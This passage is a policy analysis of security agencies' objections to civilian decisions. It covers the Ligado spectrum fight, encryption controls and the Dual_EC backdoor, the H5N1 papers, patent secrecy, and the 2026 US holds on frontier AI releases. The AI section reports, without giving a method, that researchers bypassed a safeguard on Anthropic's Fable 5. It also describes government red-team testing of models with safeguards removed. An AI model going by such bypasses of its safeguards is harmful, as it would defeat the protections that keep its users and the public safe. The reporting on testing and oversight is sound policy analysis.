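The act also commissioned a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Its committee reviewed existing tests of receivers, heard from both sides and made some calculations of its own, but ran no new tests. Members with security clearances read the Pentagon's classified results, which the committee discussed in a classified annex. Congress asked the committee which test of harm was better, how likely interference was, and whether the FCC's conditions would work, but not whether the FCC should have approved the network.

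The committee published its report in September 2022 and endorsed neither test. It found the signal-to-noise ratio more informative than position errors, because the ratio also helps predict whether a receiver can find satellites or keep accurate time. Roberson had averaged positions over three minutes, which could hide a brief loss of signal that would ruin a survey. But the committee considered a fixed limit of 1 decibel too cautious for most uses. Other assumptions could matter far more than the choice of test. Estimates of the power reaching a receiver could differ by tens of decibels, depending on whether the testers assumed a clear line of sight or buildings in the way.

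On actual harm, the National Academies separated the types of receiver:

- Most commercial receivers for general navigation, timing, mobile phones and certified aviation would not suffer significant harmful interference.
- High-precision receivers were the most vulnerable, with the largest share of tested units suffering significant harm.
- Iridium satellite terminals would suffer harmful interference within up to 732 metres of a Ligado customer's device.

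The Iridium finding is a particular problem for the FCC's approach because the interference comes from the phones and sensors of Ligado's customers. These devices move around, so spacing out the base stations does not prevent the interference. The committee had seen no test results for Iridium, so it based this finding on Iridium's own analysis. Several members confirmed the core result with separate calculations.

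The committee thought that the FCC's conditions might work, but that many would be impractical without extensive discussion between Ligado and the agencies. Replacing a military receiver with a newer model could be a good solution if the military had already approved one. Otherwise, testing and approval would take unacceptably long.

Both sides could accurately cite the study in their favor. Ligado could say the committee had confirmed that most receivers would not be harmed, that the 1 decibel limit was overcautious, and that every manufacturer could build receivers that worked alongside its network. Opponents could point to the harm to high-precision receivers and Iridium, and to the doubts about repairs. The Pentagon had also told the committee that the network would cause unacceptable interference to its missions, but it published no supporting data. Outsiders therefore still cannot check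 the military objection, which was the most important one.

### What happened to the network

Ligado called off its first planned deployment, in northern Virginia, the same month. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, owing more than $8 billion. Its recovery plan relied on AST SpaceMobile, a company whose satellites connect directly to ordinary phones, paying for long-term use of Ligado's frequencies.

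In August 2026, *Aviation Groups, Iridium Still Don’t Like Ligado-AST Space Mobile Deal* (Neenan, 2026) reported that several aviation groups and others still opposed that deal. They argued that it would make a ground network on the same frequencies effectively impossible. If they are right, the deal would leave Ligado with an approval it cannot use, regardless of who was right about GPS.

### Who pays if the objector wins after the approval

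In October 2023 Ligado sued the government in the Court of Federal Claims, seeking compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Ligado alleged that the Pentagon was using its licensed frequencies for the Pentagon's own systems, and that the Pentagon, NTIA and Commerce had withheld the cooperation Ligado needed to meet the FCC's conditions. *Ligado Now Claiming $50 Billion in Damages By Defense Department* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the systems are secret. Ligado originally claimed about $39 billion, then raised this to $50 billion in a new complaint in September 2026. *Ligado Says Damages Rise To $50B In Gov't Takings Case* (Cole, 2026) attributes the increase to interest.

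Ligado doesn't have to show that the Pentagon broke the law, because the government owes compensation for lawful takings too. But it does have to show that it owned something. The Communications Act lets licensees use radio channels but rules out their ownership, and the Supreme Court wrote in 1940 that a licence gives nobody a property right. Ligado answers that this only protects the FCC, which can change or revoke a licence, and not other agencies. (A tenant whose landlord can end the lease may still complain if a stranger moves in.)

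The claims court accepted most of this in November 2024, though it rejected the claim that Congress had taken Ligado's property through the defence act. The government appealed, and the Federal Circuit ruled on 9 March 2026:

| Question | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Can the claims court hear the case? | Yes; affirmed |
| Were the agencies acting within their general duties, as a takings claim requires? | Ligado's claim is adequate on this point; affirmed |
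| Does the licence give Ligado property rights against agencies other than the FCC? | Not decided; sent back |
| Could the Pentagon's use of the frequencies count as a physical taking, like occupying land? | Not decided; sent back |

The ruling sets no binding precedent, but its discussion of NTIA's authority matters for any dispute over spectrum. Ligado had argued that only the FCC could decide who used these frequencies. Judge Taranto noted that the Communications Act exempts the government's own radio stations from the FCC's licensing power. The president assigns their frequencies, a power NTIA now exercises. The official table of frequencies also lists Ligado's bands as shared between federal and other users. Ligado pointed out that the main federal use is currently receivers in the part of the band that satellites use to transmit to Earth. The court did not settle the point, but said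 that NTIA's authority "might undermine, weaken, or complicate" Ligado's claim to sole use. The FCC's final decision on a company's licence may therefore not determine what federal agencies can do on the same frequencies.

The judges also doubted Ligado's claim about the agencies' non-cooperation. The FCC's order did not legally require the agencies to cooperate, but it set conditions on Ligado's right to operate that Ligado could meet only if they did. Ligado may have had no property right until it met those conditions. It told the court that it had now met all but one, and that the remaining one applied only to its main downlink band, but it had not yet supplied any proof.

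On 28 October 2026 the Justice Department asked the claims court to dismiss the new complaint, again arguing that a licence carries no property rights (Neenan, 2026, *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case*). A final answer may be years away. During the appeal, Chief Judge Kimberly Moore said the case was "destined for the Supreme Court" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Federal Circuit Sends Spectrum Property Rights Case Back for More Briefing*).

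The court's ruling will affect how much a company risks by investing in an approved technology that a security agency still opposes. USTelecom, a trade group, told the court that carriers would be less willing to buy licences and build networks if other agencies could use the frequencies without paying. A win for Ligado would give the government as a whole a reason to settle objections before approval. It might not change the Pentagon's behaviour much, because the Treasury usually pays such judgments from a general fund rather than the responsible agency's budget.

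### Two readings of the case

People who think the FCC gave too little weight to the security evidence have a fair amount of support. The FCC relied heavily on tests that Ligado had paid for. It also imposed a repair duty that the owner of the receivers had called unworkable two months earlier, and an independent committee later shared some of those doubts. But these critics have to explain why the Pentagon put so little on the public record for four years after its own tests. FCC engineers had taken part in NTIA's technical group, so they knew of the other side's analysis, and they still supported approval. The National Academies' findings on ordinary receivers also suggest the FCC was largely right about most of the devices in the dispute.

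Ligado's supporters believe the Pentagon lost at the FCC, which had the final decision, and then blocked the result by other means. The agencies' alleged refusal to cooperate and the defence act both fit this account. But Congress is entitled to change a regulator's decision, and NTIA was entitled to ask the FCC to reconsider. The Pentagon also had an obvious reason not to give a company a list of weapons whose navigation was easy to disrupt. Ligado accepted a licence that depended on agencies that had already opposed it and that the FCC could not command.

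The alleged secret systems could change which of these readings is more convincing. If the Pentagon was already using Ligado's frequencies and never told any FCC official with a security clearance, the commissioners spent years weighing a danger to GPS without knowing about a more direct conflict. That would be a serious failure by the Pentagon, but it would also mean the FCC approved the network on incomplete facts. If the FCC did know, it approved a network that it had reason to think could not operate. No court has yet tested the allegation.

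Even without knowing the answer, the FCC could have avoided part of the problem. Before voting, it could have asked each agency to commit in writing to the steps the conditions required of it. If an agency refused, the FCC could have chosen a condition it could enforce alone, such as keeping base stations a fixed distance from military sites. That condition would not have protected aircraft or vehicles passing through a city, and Ligado might have found the remaining network too small to be worth building. But Ligado would have found that out before spending several more years and a lot of borrowed money.

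## Objections to publishing knowledge: encryption and influenza research

Unlike Ligado's licence, a published paper cannot be recalled, and a late objection mostly draws attention to it. The same is true of an AI model once its developer has posted the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. A security agency therefore has to act before publication, when the First Amendment's protection of speech limits the American government most.

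### Stopping speech in advance

American courts call an official ban on publishing something a prior restraint, and presume it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three in *New York Times v. United States*, because the government had not justified the ban. The justices did not agree on what would justify such a ban.

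In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher with similar information. The order could no longer keep the information secret, and the government dropped its case.

The government has more control over people who take its money or have access to its secrets. It can classify research that it pays for, require officials with security clearances to submit their manuscripts for review, or decline to fund a project. President Reagan's 1985 directive NSDD-189 made classification the way to control federally funded basic research and left unclassified research unrestricted as far as possible. This works if someone spots the danger at the start, but it gives officials little guidance when unclassified work looks dangerous only after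 scientists have written it up.

### How the NSA kept its influence over civilian encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, has a conflict of interest over encryption. It wants strong encryption for the American government's messages, but it also reads foreign messages, which is easier when everyone else's encryption is weak.

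A 1984 presidential directive made the NSA's director responsible for the security of all U.S. information systems. An NSA official later wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive, in a memo quoted in *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a web page by the privacy group EPIC. Congress passed the act of that name in 1987 and returned responsibility for civilian systems to a civilian agency, as Agres reported in *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* (1988). The act required a Commerce Department body, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to set security standards for federal computers, drawing on the NSA's technical advice "where appropriate".

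In March 1989 NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum of understanding. NIST's acting director said that it provided "a structure for discussions" when security and civilian interests conflicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The text, reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, also set up a Technical Working Group to review new security techniques before NIST disclosed them to the public. The NSA chose half of the group's members. If the agencies could not agree on an issue within 60 days, either could refer it to the secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and no action could be taken until it was resolved.

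The NSA could thus impose a hold with no time limit, although its legal role was to advise. The FCC's memorandum with NTIA gives neither agency that power. NIST also agreed to accept the NSA's ratings of secure systems without further evaluation, according to GAO (1989). In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, Socolar (1989) warned a House subcommittee that NIST appeared to have given the NSA more than the consultative role Congress intended.

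The partnership soon produced the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993 as a device for encrypting phone calls with a secret cipher designed by the NSA. NIST and a Treasury office would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. NIST made the system a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, although nearly all the public comments opposed it. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption. Few private customers wanted a phone that let officials listen to their calls, and the scheme faded.

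Clipper's back door was public, but the NSA reportedly hid a weakness in a later standard. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating random numbers, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out that whoever chose the method's built-in constants could have kept a secret number that made its output predictable. NIST left the method in the standard for years. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the method. NIST then advised against using it, and dropped it from the final revised standard in 2015.

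NIST's outside advisers examined the Dual_EC failure in 2014. NIST had the final decision on the standard, but it had too few people able to challenge the NSA's experts. The advisers told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST has since published rules for developing standards openly, and it used a public contest to choose new encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. The law still requires it to consult the NSA.

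### Encryption exports and the Bernstein case

The NSA had more influence over exports. Until 1996 the State Department treated most encryption software as a munition and relied on the NSA to review licence applications. Many companies sold products with strong encryption at home and weaker versions abroad. Posting code on the internet counted as an export because foreigners could download it, so arms-export rules also governed what mathematicians could publish. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export Bruce Schneier's printed book *Applied Cryptography* without a licence but needed one for a floppy disk containing code from it.

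Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked in 1992 whether he could publish his encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him to get a licence. He sued in 1995, and the next year a federal judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export procedure, which had four levels of decision and appeal. He also gave a vote on encryption cases to the Justice Department, which includes the FBI. The FBI feared that encryption would make wiretaps useless, so the move to a civilian regulator also added a department with reason to object to exports. Clinton's order stated that an export could do harm even if foreign companies already sold something comparable. Commerce's later test for satellite images assumes nearly the opposite.

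Commerce's rules exempted printed source code but not the same code in electronic form. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein, two to one, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority treated the rules as a prior restraint on scientific expression. It found that Commerce's procedure lacked safeguards that the Supreme Court had required of film censors in 1965, such as a short time limit and prompt review by a judge. The 90-day limit stopped applying once a case reached the president, and an applicant could not challenge a refusal in court. The procedure was therefore too open-ended to apply to authors, even if it might be tolerable for sellers of machine tools. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a way of controlling a computer, which made it closer to a machine than to an essay.

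The panel's ruling never became settled law because the court withdrew it in September 1999 to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing took place. From January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review. Anyone could post freely available encryption source code after sending officials a copy or its web address.

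Commercial pressure was probably the main reason the government relaxed export controls on finished products. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and by 1999 more than half the House had sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. The controls were also becoming less effective, since strong encryption programs already circulated abroad. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that backed Bernstein, built a machine for under $250,000 that cracked the government's standard 56-bit cipher in less than three days. No court had ordered Commerce to let companies export finished products. The courts' influence is easier to see in the much lighter rule for source code, which covered the part of the case that Bernstein had been winning.

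Outsiders can't tell how much the NSA gained from the years of export controls, because the messages it read are secret. The harm became apparent later. Software makers had left the weak "export-grade" ciphers in their products, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers and servers into using them.

### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, American officials faced a dispute over two papers that no U.S. export office had stopped. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how influenza might spread among people. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

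The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had paid for both studies, and neither was classified. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent advisory committee, for advice. In December the board recommended leaving out details that could help someone misuse the work. The NIH agreed, and both journals held off publishing the papers although the advice was not binding, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

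The plan was to give selected scientists the full information, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant*. This would have been a staged release, in which a small vetted group gets something before, or instead of, the public. But no system existed for choosing the scientists, sending them the material securely and dealing with several legal questions, and the board was still asking for one in March.

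At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the revised papers, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after scientific clarifications.

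The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the findings to help officials watch for dangerous strains in nature, and feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States withheld information relevant to their health. The six dissenters interpreted Fouchier's data differently and thought his paper would enable misuse. They doubted that the benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

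One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. Outsiders can compare his complaint with the board's published reasoning, but not with the classified briefing.

The health secretary and the NIH's director accepted the advice in April and told the journals, according to NIH (2012). The Dutch government had a stronger power, because it treated sending Fouchier's manuscript abroad as an export of controlled technology that needed a licence under European law. He applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April. His institution challenged the requirement in court on principle, and in 2013 a Dutch court ruled that he had needed the licence. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving open whether he had needed one.

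*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The delay gave the authors time to correct misunderstandings about their results, but the essential methods, which the board had wanted to withhold in December, still became public.

### Moving the objection to the funding decision

The board concluded that officials should look for such risks before researchers start an experiment. A federal policy issued that March required agencies to review certain research they funded. In 2014 the government added duties for research institutions, and that October it paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in 2017, when the health department began reviewing such proposals case by case.

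A broader replacement was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The government released the new policy on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), more than ten months after the deadline.

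The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers work likely to make a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, with potentially serious consequences for society. It handles doubtful proposals in this order:

1. The lead scientist assesses the project and states in writing whether it might qualify.
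2. A review group at the scientist's institution helps analyse the risks and benefits. If the funding agency is considering the proposal, the group also helps write a plan for preventing dangerous work.
3. A single national review body examines the plan and advises the agency, if practicable within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases.
4. The agency decides whether to pay, and makes the plan a condition of the money.

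Defence and intelligence agencies get a chance to share information with the national review body, whose members must include people with national security expertise, but the agencies have no separate veto. The policy also counts dangerous information as a possible harm of an experiment, so reviewers can consider the eventual paper before anyone has results to publish. The policy is much weaker once a paper exists. Journal editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual, and scientists should describe their precautions if the journal asks.

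The policy reaches few researchers who don't take federal money. Institutions with federal grants have to report relevant work that others pay for, but according to a footnote, stopping all such research would require Congress to act. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed these experiments, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he writes that work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's would now be ineligible for federal money.

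The policy of 20 July 2026 also prolonged an existing hold. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that projects the NIH flagged in June 2025 remain suspended until agencies finish their guidance and set up the review system. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, and another gives them 180 days to issue department-level guidance. The later deadline falls in January 2027, by which time a scientist whose project turns out to be acceptable could have waited a year and a half.

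Denying funding at the proposal stage avoids most of the constitutional problems with banning a paper. But reviewers then have to predict what an experiment will produce, and a proposal for useful vaccine research can look much like one for dangerous research.

### Patent secrecy orders

Unlike other authors, inventors who want a patent must submit their work to the government, described well enough for a skilled person to make the invention. Under section 181 of title 35 of the United States Code, the Patent Office screens applications and sends sensitive ones to the relevant security agencies. If an agency head finds a danger, the Commissioner for Patents "must issue" a secrecy order, according to a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025).

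The inventor may then face prison for revealing the invention, although some orders are milder and mainly restrict exports. In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the U.S. Code requires the Commissioner to renew it whenever the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. Inventors can ask for its removal and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. But they may not know what worried the agency, and Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, thinks this makes success unlikely. The Patent Office's current list of sensitive subjects is secret. The latest version the public can read, from 1971, includes inflatable boats and solar generators.

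At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which publishes Patent Office figures. Over the preceding year, agencies requested 356 new orders, almost three times as many as the year before, and the government lifted 40. An anonymous web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, gives a total of 6,543 for 2025, which is consistent with the 2024 count, but no official figure confirms it.

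Most orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for. Private inventors received 76 new orders in the five years to September 2024, with none in the final year. An order can destroy an inventor's business, and the law entitles private inventors to compensation. They first claim it from the agency that requested the order and can then sue. A House committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real", as Nestor recounts. Two inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

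The Damnjanovics also argued that the orders had violated their freedom of speech. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), the court rejected that claim because the government had already lifted the orders. An agency can therefore avoid a constitutional ruling by withdrawing orders it might fail to defend in court. Public protest has sometimes ended an order faster than a lawsuit. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order covering an encryption device. The government withdrew it within about two months, after his university objected publicly.

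### Who decided, and what the delay achieved

| | Encryption | Bird flu papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the final decision | NIST for federal standards; State and later Commerce for exports, subject to the president | The journals and authors in the United States; the Dutch government for Fouchier's export licence | The security agency, in effect, because its finding binds the Commissioner |
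| Did officials publish their reasons? | They published the rules but kept much of the intelligence case secret | The board published both sides' arguments but not the classified briefing | Usually not; the current list of sensitive subjects is secret |
| Did the delay achieve its aim? | Probably in part, until strong products spread abroad | It improved the papers but did not keep the methods secret | Unknown for most orders |

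The security agencies' legal power does not predict their influence very well. The biosecurity board had no power over *Science* or *Nature*, yet both journals waited for months to publish. The NSA only advised on standards, yet NIST approved the NSA's flawed method and kept it for years. In both cases the civilian side trusted the adviser. The journals could read the board's reasons and respond to them, but NIST could not see what the NSA knew about the method it had designed.

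Secrecy orders are the strongest power of the three and the hardest to evaluate. Agencies rarely explain what would have happened if an invention had become public, and an inventor under an order can't ask outside experts to check. The orders also can't always keep an invention secret. American patent law generally lets inventors apply up to a year after they first publish an invention, so an agency may order secrecy for something that foreign engineers have already read about. An American order also doesn't stop a foreign inventor who has the same idea independently.

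## The disputes over releasing AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the American government held back two companies' newest AI models, although no federal law requires a developer to get permission before launching a model. The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and officials asked OpenAI to limit a launch. Both companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time.

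A few official texts and company statements document the main events. Almost everything known about who in government disagreed with whom comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### CAISI's testing agreements

Until June, developers dealt mainly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing unit within the Commerce Department's NIST. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before public release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from August 2024, and had renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

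NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the testing works. Developers often provide a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

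The announcement gave CAISI no authority over model launches. A security agency worried about a model could raise its concerns with the developer through CAISI, but neither body could require the developer to delay the release.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cyber security on 21 May. According to the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Its third section, on the release of models, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing process and a framework for working with developers.

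| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the testing process and the framework | The Treasury; the Pentagon, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through its cyber security agency, CISA | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology adviser; the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST's director |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science and technology adviser, CISA's director and other Pentagon officials |

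The testing process consists of classified benchmarks for a model's cyber abilities. A model that passes the threshold is a covered frontier model. The order clearly puts the NSA's director in charge of the threshold, but it is less clear about who decides whether a particular model passes, because it has developers ask "the Federal Government".

The framework is voluntary and lets a developer do three things:

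1. It can ask whether a model under development is covered.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that receive a model before the public does.
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the first outside partners get the model, and the order sets no length for the partner stage. A developer that gave the government access on 1 September could send the model to partners on 1 October and still have no date for a public launch.

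The last clause of the section bars anyone from reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The clause limits only what officials can do under the order, and a later section preserves the powers agencies already have by statute. Commerce relied on one of those powers ten days later.

The order also has no procedure for objecting to a release. It doesn't specify who may request a delay if testers find something alarming, what evidence they need, who decides or where the developer can appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found other gaps. The order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing budgets, and a voluntary review could miss dangers if major developers stay out or the testing time is too short.

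According to BGR, the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The draft had officials consult NIST's director directly, and the signed order added the Secretary of Commerce above him. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the two versions were otherwise much the same. He suggested that Sacks had won a battle over delay but "lost the war".

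Adding a cabinet secretary gave Commerce more senior representation, but the department still has only an advisory role. The NSA designs the process with the Treasury and Homeland Security. This reverses the usual roles, since Commerce employs the government's main AI testers.

### Who should test the models

The week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while officials put the order into effect. The report, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited people familiar with the matter. They said one of the officials responsible was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office coordinates cyber security policy. They also said the White House had told CAISI to take down its announcement of the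 May agreements. CAISI kept testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

These sources described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had both wanted security to count for more in evaluating models. Other officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, the only official quoted by name, replied that the entire administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

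CAISI had little standing to resist. In April the White House had asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his starting. His replacement lasted a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Journal reported that a presidential memorandum of 5 June on AI for national security mentioned security officials but not CAISI in its passage on AI threats.

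There is a reasonable case for giving security agencies more of the work. The order's threshold concerns how useful a model is in cyberattacks, and much of what the government knows about how skilled attackers operate is classified and held by the NSA. The NSA also has staff and computers that a $10 million office can't match.

A civilian unit can share its findings with outside researchers, who may spot mistakes. Analysts told the Journal that security agencies probably wouldn't share theirs. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI, arguing that it could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies. Some analysts also warned that developers might rethink their plans if security officials could slow a launch, which is a serious problem for a scheme that depends on developers volunteering. Sacks worried that an overzealous process could hold back innovation whoever ran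 it.

The NSA has the same conflict of interest here as it had over encryption, because it has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws. Weakening CAISI would leave civilian agencies with too few experts to challenge the NSA, the same problem NIST had with Dual_EC.

The argument about expertise supports letting the NSA run the most sensitive cyber tests. It is a much weaker reason to stop CAISI from publishing unclassified results, particularly because the May agreements already provided for classified testing and for experts from other agencies.

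### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: from launch to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few organisations that would use it to defend their own systems.

The government had tested Fable 5 first. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private groups and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the launch, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That claim rests on one unnamed source who sympathised with the company, and it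 does not specify which part of the government gave the approval.

Within three days of the launch, senior officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. After several phone calls on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm. He required the company to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or letting any foreign national use it, even inside the United States. The restriction took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

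Reuters saw a copy of the letter, in which Lutnick gave as his reason the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He cited two powers, which lawyers at Mayer Brown explain in an article on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS can also inform a single company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching foreign military intelligence. This second power needs no published rule, so the letter bound only Anthropic.

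The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

### What the two sides said about 12 June

The government's account comes mainly from a senior official who spoke anonymously to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic gave part of its account in signed statements, but the details of the phone calls come from an unnamed person close to the company.

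| Point in dispute | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What officials expected | They had made clear that the launch would be the first test case for the new executive order (several unnamed sources) | The government tested the model and approved its release (unnamed source) |
| How the company responded | It brushed off the first warnings and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a retreat and out of reach (unnamed officials and sources) | Its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything (unnamed source) |
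| What officials asked for | A fix for the problem, which the company didn't take seriously enough (unnamed official) | Withdrawal of Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem (unnamed source) |
| How serious the problem was | It gave users the full cyber abilities of the restricted model (unnamed officials) | It revealed nothing that weaker models on the market couldn't do (company statement) |

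The last point matters most, because a grave enough danger could excuse a hasty procedure. The public evidence on it favors Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names the competing and older models that produced the same results in the company's own tests. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* noted that the abilities described in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the government appears to have published no analysis to compare with Anthropic's.

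The two sides were also partly measuring different things, as Ligado and the Pentagon did with GPS receivers. A successful bypass shows that a safeguard can fail, even if the first result is harmless, and an official who learns of one can't be sure what the next will reveal. Anthropic instead asked whether the user had gained any new ability to do damage. It pointed out that the industry had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass is, and has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

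Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but it argued that this power should come from a statute and follow a transparent process based on technical facts. On 12 June, by its account, officials had given it only verbal evidence, and the letter did not explain the specific concern. That falls short of the minimum the court set in the *Ralls* wind farm case. Commerce may answer that an emergency left no time, which could explain why it acted before giving its reasons, but not why the company had to work them out for itself.

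### From the ban to the settlement

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June, and Cairncross joined them. The company could in theory have applied for a licence, which might have sent the case through the usual review by other departments, but the two sides negotiated directly. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Fortune (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei kept his distance, which reduced friction.

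On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners of Mythos 5 from the licence requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could then restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government let the version with fewer safeguards return first, which made sense because it knew who would be using it.

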